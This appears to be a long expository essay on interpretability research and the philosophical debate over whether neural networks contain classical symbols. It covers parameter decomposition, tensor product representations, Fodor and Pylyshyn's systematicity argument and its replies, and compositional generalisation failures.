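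The heuristics appeared gradually during the training of Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model from different stages. They already accounted for most of the arithmetic ability in the earliest copy that could do the task well, so they did not replace an earlier method. Another 2024 study, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, also described Othello-GPT's choice of legal moves as a bag of heuristics.

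This conflicts less with the findings on Claude than the terms "algorithm" and "heuristics" suggest. A feature for sums near 92 and a feature for sums ending in 5 are also partial rules. If each rule were completely reliable and together they always left one answer, they would form an exact procedure for addition, although not the one taught in schools. The models fall short because the rules are unreliable. The design of the experiment may also have mattered, because Llama 3 reads a number up to 1,000 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Both studies concern answers that the model gives immediately, without writing out its working.

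### Taking the weights apart

Attribution graphs describe how activations affect one another on one prompt. The weights stay the same for every prompt, so they should contain whatever procedures the network can carry out. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights themselves into parts. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices,

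W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

Each of these parts, called a subcomponent, measures the input along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. In the toy code with "cats" as (2, 1) and "dogs" as (1, 2), a subcomponent with V = (1, −1) and U = (0, 3) would turn "cats" into (0, 3) and "dogs" into (0, −3). There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so their directions need not be at right angles.

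A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. The researchers want one in which the network needs only a few subcomponents at a time, so they train a second network to give every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. If g is 0, weakening or deleting the subcomponent should not change the output.

Deleting all the unimportant subcomponents together is not a sufficient test, because their effects can cancel. If one adds 5 to the score of a word and another subtracts 5, deleting both has no effect, but deleting either one does, so both take part in the computation. The method therefore multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1 and requires the output to stay nearly the same for any choice of these numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that chose the numbers at random. The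 2026 method also searches for the choice that changes the output most, and is called adversarial parameter decomposition because of this search.

This requirement excludes a trivial solution. For each training text, one could invent a separate set of weights that produces the right output and call all the other weights unimportant. The resulting lookup table would have no connection to how the network works, and it would fail the requirement because turning on some of the "unimportant" weights would ruin the output.

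### Ten thousand subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. They compared the model's prediction loss with and without the unimportant subcomponents. They also worked out how much of the original training it would take to reach the loss measured without them.

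| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Unimportant subcomponents deleted | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column suggests that the subcomponents marked as important leave out much of what the model learned late in training, even though the increase in loss looks small. With the usual training objectives, the method still gave better predictions than transcoders for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives.

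The subcomponents also seem less arbitrary than dictionary features. The number of features transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the size of their dictionaries. The researchers' own method used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, by a slightly different count, even as they varied the number allowed from half to four times the original.

The method can also decompose attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents made tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Their weights were spread over several attention heads. Deleting one of the pair reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting other subcomponents of the same kind had little effect. Several heads can therefore share even a simple step like attending to the previous token, which induction heads rely on.

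### Pronouns and brackets

The model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents that mattered for this prediction and kept 150. In one of the main pathways, attention carried information about the princess's gender to the word "lost". In another, subcomponents that responded to the verb made a pronoun more likely. Deleting a subcomponent at the end of the first pathway changed the model's top prediction to "his".

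The researchers then repeated the search without the adversarial test. This time, six subcomponents were enough, and with only those six the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895. Their graph looks like a rule that combines gender with the need for a pronoun. When the researchers turned on a harmful selection of the subcomponents left out of the graph, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce the word, but the full model also has to suppress pathways that lead to other words. The researchers think many published circuits may be incomplete for the same reason.

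For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the graph for the princess. The pathway for female gender was missing, as expected. When the researchers ran the sentence about the princess using only the six main subcomponents for the prince, the model predicted "his". It may therefore use male pronouns by default and need evidence to change them.

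A second example looks more like a formal rule. After "< u , v", the model predicted the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Deleting two subcomponents in the later layers reduced this to 0.046, and the model favoured other closing symbols, such as ")". It still seemed to represent that something was open, but not which symbol would close it. Attention in several layers carried information about the opening bracket to the last position, and what arrived in the first of these layers helped the next one attend to an opening bracket. The graph for this prediction contained 158 subcomponents, most of which seemed to specialise in closing symbols.

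### Editing a subcomponent

If a subcomponent does a known job, changing it should change the network's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output direction to promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

This resembles changing a line in a program, although the network does not process the subcomponent as an instruction. The edit also had side effects, and ordinary training on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model had unusually specialised subcomponents. The edit is therefore evidence that they had identified what one subcomponent does, but not that such edits will usually work.

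As in the graphs for Claude, an arrow in their graphs shows the strength of an effect on one prompt, not the function that connects two parts, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The decomposition also fails under a strong enough test. After 20 steps of searching for harmful changes to the unimportant subcomponents, the model's predictions differed from the original by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no difference, and after 160 steps they differed by over 25. Some of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore affect the output in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think that a good decomposition must survive every such search, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

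Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to interpret. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero, so each unit has few connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found a single short description of what a weight is used for in 12–31% of cases.

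## How the structures found compare with classical symbols

Researchers have changed a network's internal representation of a sentence's subject, traced a value from one variable to the next, and analyzed the weights that determine which closing bracket a network produces. These results look like pieces of a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that such a resemblance would not help connectionists, because a network without structured symbols can't explain human thought, and a network that has them only implements the older symbolic theory.

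### The argument from systematicity

Classical theorists already had an argument from productivity. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences, it says, and a finite mind can only manage this by building long representations out of shorter ones. David Rumelhart and James McClelland did not accept that human abilities are unlimited in this way, and pointed out that people can barely follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed memory for this, since sentences like "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also put clauses inside clauses and are easy to understand. They still thought the argument was sound, but they offered another that does not depend on unlimited abilities:

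1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts are representations made of the same parts.
3. In a connectionist network, one state can cause another, but no state has another as a part.
4. So the mind is not a connectionist network, unless the network is only the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

To support the claim that thought is systematic, they compare native speakers with someone who has memorised a phrase book. That person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps, though they do have gaps in vocabulary (one can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer"), so the claim is only about how words combine. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses,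 thought must be systematic too.

Shared parts would explain this. Suppose English has the sentence pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. Anyone who has mastered the pattern can then understand "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were a single sign without parts, understanding one wouldn't help with another, just as knowing the word "rabbit" doesn't help with "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn add that no other explanation seems to be available, so their argument would lose much of its force if someone found one.

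*Systematicity redux*, a later defence of the argument, presents its conclusion as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to the classical theory. Connectionists therefore need a network that is systematic without implementing a language of thought.

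According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, critics have mostly replied either that suitable networks are more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that people are less so. The philosopher David Chalmers objected instead that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument would apply to every neural network, including those that implement a symbol system. The brain is a neural network, so the argument would also imply that human thought is not systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt implementations of symbol systems in their conclusion, but their third step allows no exceptions. That step is true of the simple networks they describe, but they needed to show that it is true of all networks that do not implement a symbol system.

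### Parts that can be recovered but are not there

Smolensky's tensor product representation challenges that third step. It encodes "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" with the same filler and role vectors, so a network that can build one has everything it needs to build the other. But the vector for a whole sentence need not contain a copy of the vector for "cats".

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, introduced a distinction for such cases. A representation is concatenative if it literally contains a token of each of its parts, as the written formula "P&Q" contains a "P". It is functionally compositional if there are general and reliable processes for building it from its parts and for getting the parts back. Every concatenative code used in logic or computing is also functionally compositional, but the reverse does not hold.

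His example is a way of writing logical formulas as single numbers, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose "not" has the number 3 and the statement P has the number 5. The code for "not P" uses these as the powers of the first two prime numbers:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944.

To decode 1944, one divides it by 2 as many times as possible (three), then divides the remaining 243 by 3 as many times as possible (five). The counts 3 and 5 stand for "not" and P. The written numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, which illustrates van Gelder's point that "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

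Van Gelder argues that a defender of symbols who calls the difference a detail of implementation concedes too much. Classical theorists explain what a machine does by the physical presence of symbols in its expressions, so if the symbols are not physically there, they need another explanation.

### Processing without unpacking

In 1990, Chalmers showed that a network can transform an encoded sentence without extracting its words. If the network had to decode the words, rearrange them, and encode the result, it would in effect be a symbol system. Chalmers started from Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, a network that learns to compress a sequence of words into one vector and to expand it again. He then trained a second network to turn the vector for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", directly into the vector for its passive form. The second network also worked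 on sentences he had left out of its training.

The toy tensor products for "cats chase dogs" show how this is possible. With subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), the two sentences have the codes

cats chase dogs = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and dogs chase cats = [[1, −1], [1, 1]].

Reversing the sign of the second column turns either code into the other, because it turns the subject vector into the object vector and vice versa. The same operation works for owls and mice or any other pair of fillers, without identifying them. This rule depends on structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn require, but it doesn't move symbols around.

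Chalmers's sentences were very short and came from a small vocabulary, so his experiment shows only that such processing is possible. Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder, in *On being systematically connectionist*, knew of no major supporter of the classical view who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, the philosopher Eric Lormand accepts that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but maintains that their conclusion holds despite the examples of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

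### Can an absent part cause anything?

The best-known classical reply is by Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. They argue that when a machine writes "P&Q", the "P" is present and can affect what happens next, whereas the parts of a tensor product appear only in the theorist's calculation. The network has only their sum, so in their view the parts can't cause anything. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution, which he summarised as the view that mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees.

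The objection has some force, because any sum can be split in many ways. A load of 7 kg could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. If a network's vector is just a sum, nothing seems to make "cats as subject" one of its real parts.

Interventions offer a way to test this. Replacing the subject "cats" with "dogs" in the toy code means subtracting [[1, 1], [0, 0]] and adding [[0, 0], [1, 1]], which gives

[[1, 1], [1, −1]] − [[1, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, 1]] = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

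All four numbers have changed, but unbinding the object still gives "dogs", and unbinding the subject now gives "dogs" too. If the later layers read the vector by unbinding it, the edit changes only the subject for them.

McCoy and colleagues used their DISCOVER formula to make such edits to the language model GPT-OSS. About 90% of the edits worked, including ones that moved an adjective from the subject to the object. However, edits calculated for one grammatical structure mostly failed in sentences with a different structure.

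This is good evidence against the claim that the parts can't cause anything. Of all the ways to split the vector, the split into fillers and roles predicts the effect of changing one term. That is the usual test of a cause, and it is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that the physical properties encoding a symbol's structure be the ones that produce the behaviour. However, the edits do not show that the parts are present the way "P" is present in "P&Q".

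Fodor and Pylyshyn's own account of physical symbols shows what is missing. They suppose a mapping F from expressions to physical states, with a rule such as

F[P&Q] = B(F[P], F[Q]),

where B is a physical relation between the state for P and the state for Q. A tensor product code also has a general rule for getting from the parts to the whole. But in their version, both parts have to exist at the same time, because a relation needs two things to relate. In a tensor product code, B is a calculation, and the states for the parts can be gone once it is finished. Whether this matters depends on why one wanted literal parts. If they were meant to explain how structure can affect behaviour, the edits suggest that a network can do without them.

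### The demand for a guarantee

Fodor and McLaughlin also argue that a network can be systematic only by luck. One can train a network to recognise both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", or to recognise only the first. Human thought is systematic everywhere, so they want a theory from which this follows as a matter of natural law.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common answer that classical machines give no such guarantee either. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". To rule this out, the classical theorist has to add assumptions about which rules the mind contains, and a connectionist can add assumptions about training. The demand for natural necessity therefore does not favour the classical theory, though the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley observed that if the demand is right, it is doubtful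 whether any existing connectionist system could meet it.

However, a symbolic program needs a special restriction to treat the two sentences differently, while a network trained on one-sided examples may do so by default. Systematicity in networks therefore depends on the training data. Experiments support this criticism, which is weaker than the claim that networks are systematic only by luck.

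### The four properties compared

The table compares classical symbols with the structures that researchers have found in networks.

| Property | Classical symbol | Closest finding in networks | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | A mark either is an A or is not | Models can give the same answer for a range of nearby states | Many features lie on curves, and intermediate states can affect the output |
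| Reuse | The same symbol occurs in every context | Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers to four different questions | Many swaps fail, and the formula for arithmetic did not extend to new pairs of digits and positions |
| Constituency | The whole literally contains its parts | Researchers can recover a filler or replace it without changing the others | The vector for the whole need not contain a copy of the filler's vector |
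| Structure-sensitive processing | A rule applies to anything of the right form | Edits work in the grammatical structure they were made for, and a small model follows chains of variables | Models also use shortcuts and, in arithmetic, many unreliable heuristics |

The clearest difference between vectors and classical symbols is that symbols are discrete. The average of the toy codes for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" is [[1, 0], [1, 0]]. Unbinding the subject gives (½, ½), which is half "cats" and half "dogs", and unbinding the object gives the same. No classical expression has half a word in a role. McCoy and colleagues point out that tensor products can represent such blends, and that this might help with aspects of language that are not all-or-nothing. But they tested DISCOVER only with complete fillers and roles, so its success does not show how often networks use blends.

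The evidence for reuse and for structure-sensitive processing is stronger, but it comes mostly from tasks that researchers chose for their clear structure. A network might process invented lists and simple sentences in a more symbol-like way than it processes ordinary conversation.

### Does a network have separate beliefs?

A related dispute is about beliefs rather than the parts of sentences. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some networks have nothing that corresponds to individual beliefs. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items. In their example, Alice wants to see her assistant and to send some e-mail, and believes that she can do each at her office. On this view, if she goes, either belief could have caused her to go without the other playing a part.

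Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. It stored all of them in the same weights. When they trained another network on the same statements and one more, its weights were different throughout, with no separate place for the new statement. Every judgment used the whole network, so they saw no sense in asking which stored statement had caused it. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

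The philosopher Andy Clark replied that they had looked at the wrong level. Grouping activation patterns can show that networks with different weights have much in common, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg found for NETtalk. Separate beliefs might appear in such an analysis even though no unit or weight belongs to only one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nicholas Shea similarly thinks that content belongs to clusters of activation patterns and that these clusters can play a causal role in processing.

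Clark's reply originally had a weakness, because a cluster in a diagram may have no effect on the network. Researchers have since partly addressed this by intervening on models to change the country or animal they are reasoning about, and the models then gave the answer that the new one requires. However, these states are active thoughts, and Ramsey and colleagues were mainly concerned with stored beliefs, the knowledge that a network stores but is not using.

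Some evidence also concerns stored knowledge. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses both a route through Texas and a more direct link to Austin. Researchers can suppress one step to test which route mattered, much as one can ask which of Alice's beliefs mattered. The answer is usually a matter of degree. Changing a single stored fact in a language model often means changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. Clark seems to have been right that disorderly-looking weights do not settle the question, but nobody has found a separate item for each thing a large model knows.

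The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two further limits of the 1990 argument. The network had no short-term memory, so it may have been too simple to show anything about people. Some philosophers deny that beliefs are symbols in the head, and on their view the way a network stores information would not count against the existence of beliefs.

### Three positions on symbols

"Eliminativism" can refer to Ramsey and colleagues' doubts about beliefs, but in the debate over symbols it has a different meaning. McCoy and colleagues describe three positions:

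- Eliminativists want theories of the mind to replace symbols with accounts of how networks compute. They allow that a symbolic theory may be a rough guide to behaviour, but think it often misleads.
- Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it contains one.
- Limitivists hold that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. The idea comes from Smolensky's account of soft constraints that can look like hard rules from a higher level.

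An edit that works 90% of the time is compatible with all three views. An eliminativist would say that the symbolic description is a useful summary that fails in the other 10% of cases. An implementationalist would say that the network has real symbols, and that the failures come from noise or from a mistake in the researchers' description. A limitivist would say that the network's symbols are themselves approximate.

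McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism. The edits usually work, so symbolic structure influences what GPT-OSS does, but they fail often enough that GPT-OSS does not process this structure as a true symbol system would. Their other main evidence is that the decoder read sentences better from fitted vectors than from real ones, as expected if the real vectors contain a noisy version of an exact code.

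An eliminativist could reply that the symbols mostly come from the researchers, who wrote the programs that assign words to roles and chose tasks with well-defined structures. Good predictions would not prove that the symbols exist, since astronomers once made good predictions with celestial spheres, which do not exist. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) takes a milder view, treating symbols as tools for communication and as descriptions of the subsymbolic processes that do the actual thinking.

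The comparison with celestial spheres doesn't account for the edits. McCoy and colleagues could move an adjective by changing its role, whereas an astronomer could not move a planet by turning a sphere. The eliminativist has a better case outside these tasks. McCoy and colleagues say that departures from exact structure may be useful, because they might let a network combine strict grammar with looser statistical knowledge. If most of a model's ability with language depends on such departures, a theory that begins with symbols leaves out most of what explains that ability.

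An implementationalist would answer that the 90% figure depends on the accuracy of the experiment as well as on the network. Even if a network contained a perfect symbol system, some edits would fail if the researcher had estimated its vectors slightly wrongly or assigned the wrong role to some words. The implementationalist would add that a network can have symbols and still make occasional errors, just as a computer chip can run a program even though its voltages vary. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise explain people's trouble with nested clauses by limited memory, and they note that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper.

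This is a serious objection to arguing from the average success rate. The decoder's higher score is not decisive either, because the formula starts from the correct words. Deciding between the positions requires looking at the kind of errors that networks make. If the errors were only noise, they should not depend on meaning. But in the abstract patterns that Yang and colleagues studied, the vectors for a variable still carried traces of the words that filled it, and models are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when its content conflicts with what they learned in training. This suggests that the symbols are not fully separate from their content, which favours limitivism over an exact implementation.

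But McCoy and colleagues don't specify which limit they mean. Networks might come closer to symbol systems with more training, greater size, higher numerical precision or less noise. Each leads to a different prediction, and a limitivist who chooses none can explain almost any success rate. Feng and Steinhardt found that swapping the tags of people and cities works better in larger models. This is the kind of evidence needed, but it concerns only one sort of binding.

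Even a network that exactly implements classical symbols might differ from a conventional computer in important ways. Unlike an ordinary program, a network can lose some units and perform only slightly worse, and it can learn its symbols through small adjustments to its weights.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the two sides may be describing different things. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level). Their example is bird flight. Aerodynamics explains why a wing produces lift, and anatomy explains how feathers and muscles use it.

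They argue that symbols belong at the computational level. English, logic and computer code are symbolic systems, and anyone who uses them well will behave as if following their rules. Such behaviour used to be the main evidence that people think in symbols. Neural networks now behave similarly, so it is no longer good evidence about the procedure people use. Even GPT-2, from 2019, mostly wrote grammatical sentences, and about 67% of them had a syntactic structure not found in its training data.

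The similarity has limits. Changing capitalisation or spelling can make a language model give an unsafe answer it would otherwise refuse, which Griffiths and colleagues call more piecemeal than systematic. They also stress that networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, which is partly why they want to keep symbols in the explanation.

Their argument weakens one kind of evidence for symbols in the mind, but it does not show that the mind lacks them. If a network turned out to use symbols internally, its humanlike behavior would no longer count against symbolic procedures. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, and say that support for symbols at the algorithmic level will need new evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement them. The DISCOVER results are an attempt to provide such evidence, and Thomas McCoy is an author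 of both papers. The results suggest that symbols may describe part of what happens inside a network as well as the problem it solves. They don't show the same for the brain, which McCoy and colleagues say would require studies of brain recordings.

### The hedgehog puzzle

Networks often fail to combine familiar parts in new ways, which they should be able to do if they build representations from reusable parts. In a 2020 study, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas that express their meaning. The networks got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16–35% of those that needed a new kind of combination. For example, they often made mistakes when "hedgehog" was an object if it had appeared only as a subject in training.

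Hadley asked about this case in the 1990s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguished degrees of systematicity. The weakest only requires a network to handle new sentences. Strong systematicity requires it to recognise "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never a subject in training. A still stronger kind, which the hedgehog test checks for, also requires it to process the meaning correctly.

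It is unclear why this happens to networks with compositional codes. DISCOVER predicted vectors for combinations missing from its own training data, but the networks may have been trained on those combinations. McCoy and colleagues therefore suggest that a network's code may be regular only for the combinations it was trained on.

They illustrate this with word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a vector. Its vectors are known for approximate relations such as

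king − man + woman ≈ queen.

Word2vec is a table with one entry per word, and nothing in its design connects the entries. The relation king − man + woman ≈ queen holds because training adjusted all four vectors to fit how people use the words. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, its entry would have stayed arbitrary, even though its position could be estimated from the other three vectors. The vectors have a regular structure, but word2vec can't use it to fill in a missing entry.

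The same could happen to "hedgehog". Training might lead a network to encode dogs, cats and owls as objects in a regular way without leading it to do the same for hedgehogs. Networks that read sentences are more complicated than a table, and McCoy and colleagues present this only as a possibility. One test would be to calculate the vector for "hedgehog" as an object with the formula and put it into the network. If the later layers then gave the right meaning, the network could read the new combination but not produce it. If they failed, the reading would also depend on familiar pairs, so the code would be less general than it seems.

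Li and Webb's small networks also seemed to rely less on an abstract code when more of their training words appeared in only one position. Training on words in several roles encourages a network to represent words separately from their roles, which is otherwise unnecessary. Most common nouns appear as both subjects and objects in the training data of large language models, so ordinary conversation with them rarely exposes a failure to separate the two.

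Meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks instead of one, can also help networks compose rules. Each task gives the network a few examples of invented words and then asks about new combinations of them, so it can succeed only by learning how to combine unfamiliar words. Griffiths and colleagues report that in work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, even a small network trained this way became much better at composing rules. It also matched people's answers better than a purely symbolic model did, because people also made unsystematic mistakes.

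This improvement required no change to the network's basic design, which suggests that ordinary networks are limited more by their training than by their design. The result does not explain how people become systematic. Children learn a language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, without thousands of artificial exercises, and networks trained on a similar number of words do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.
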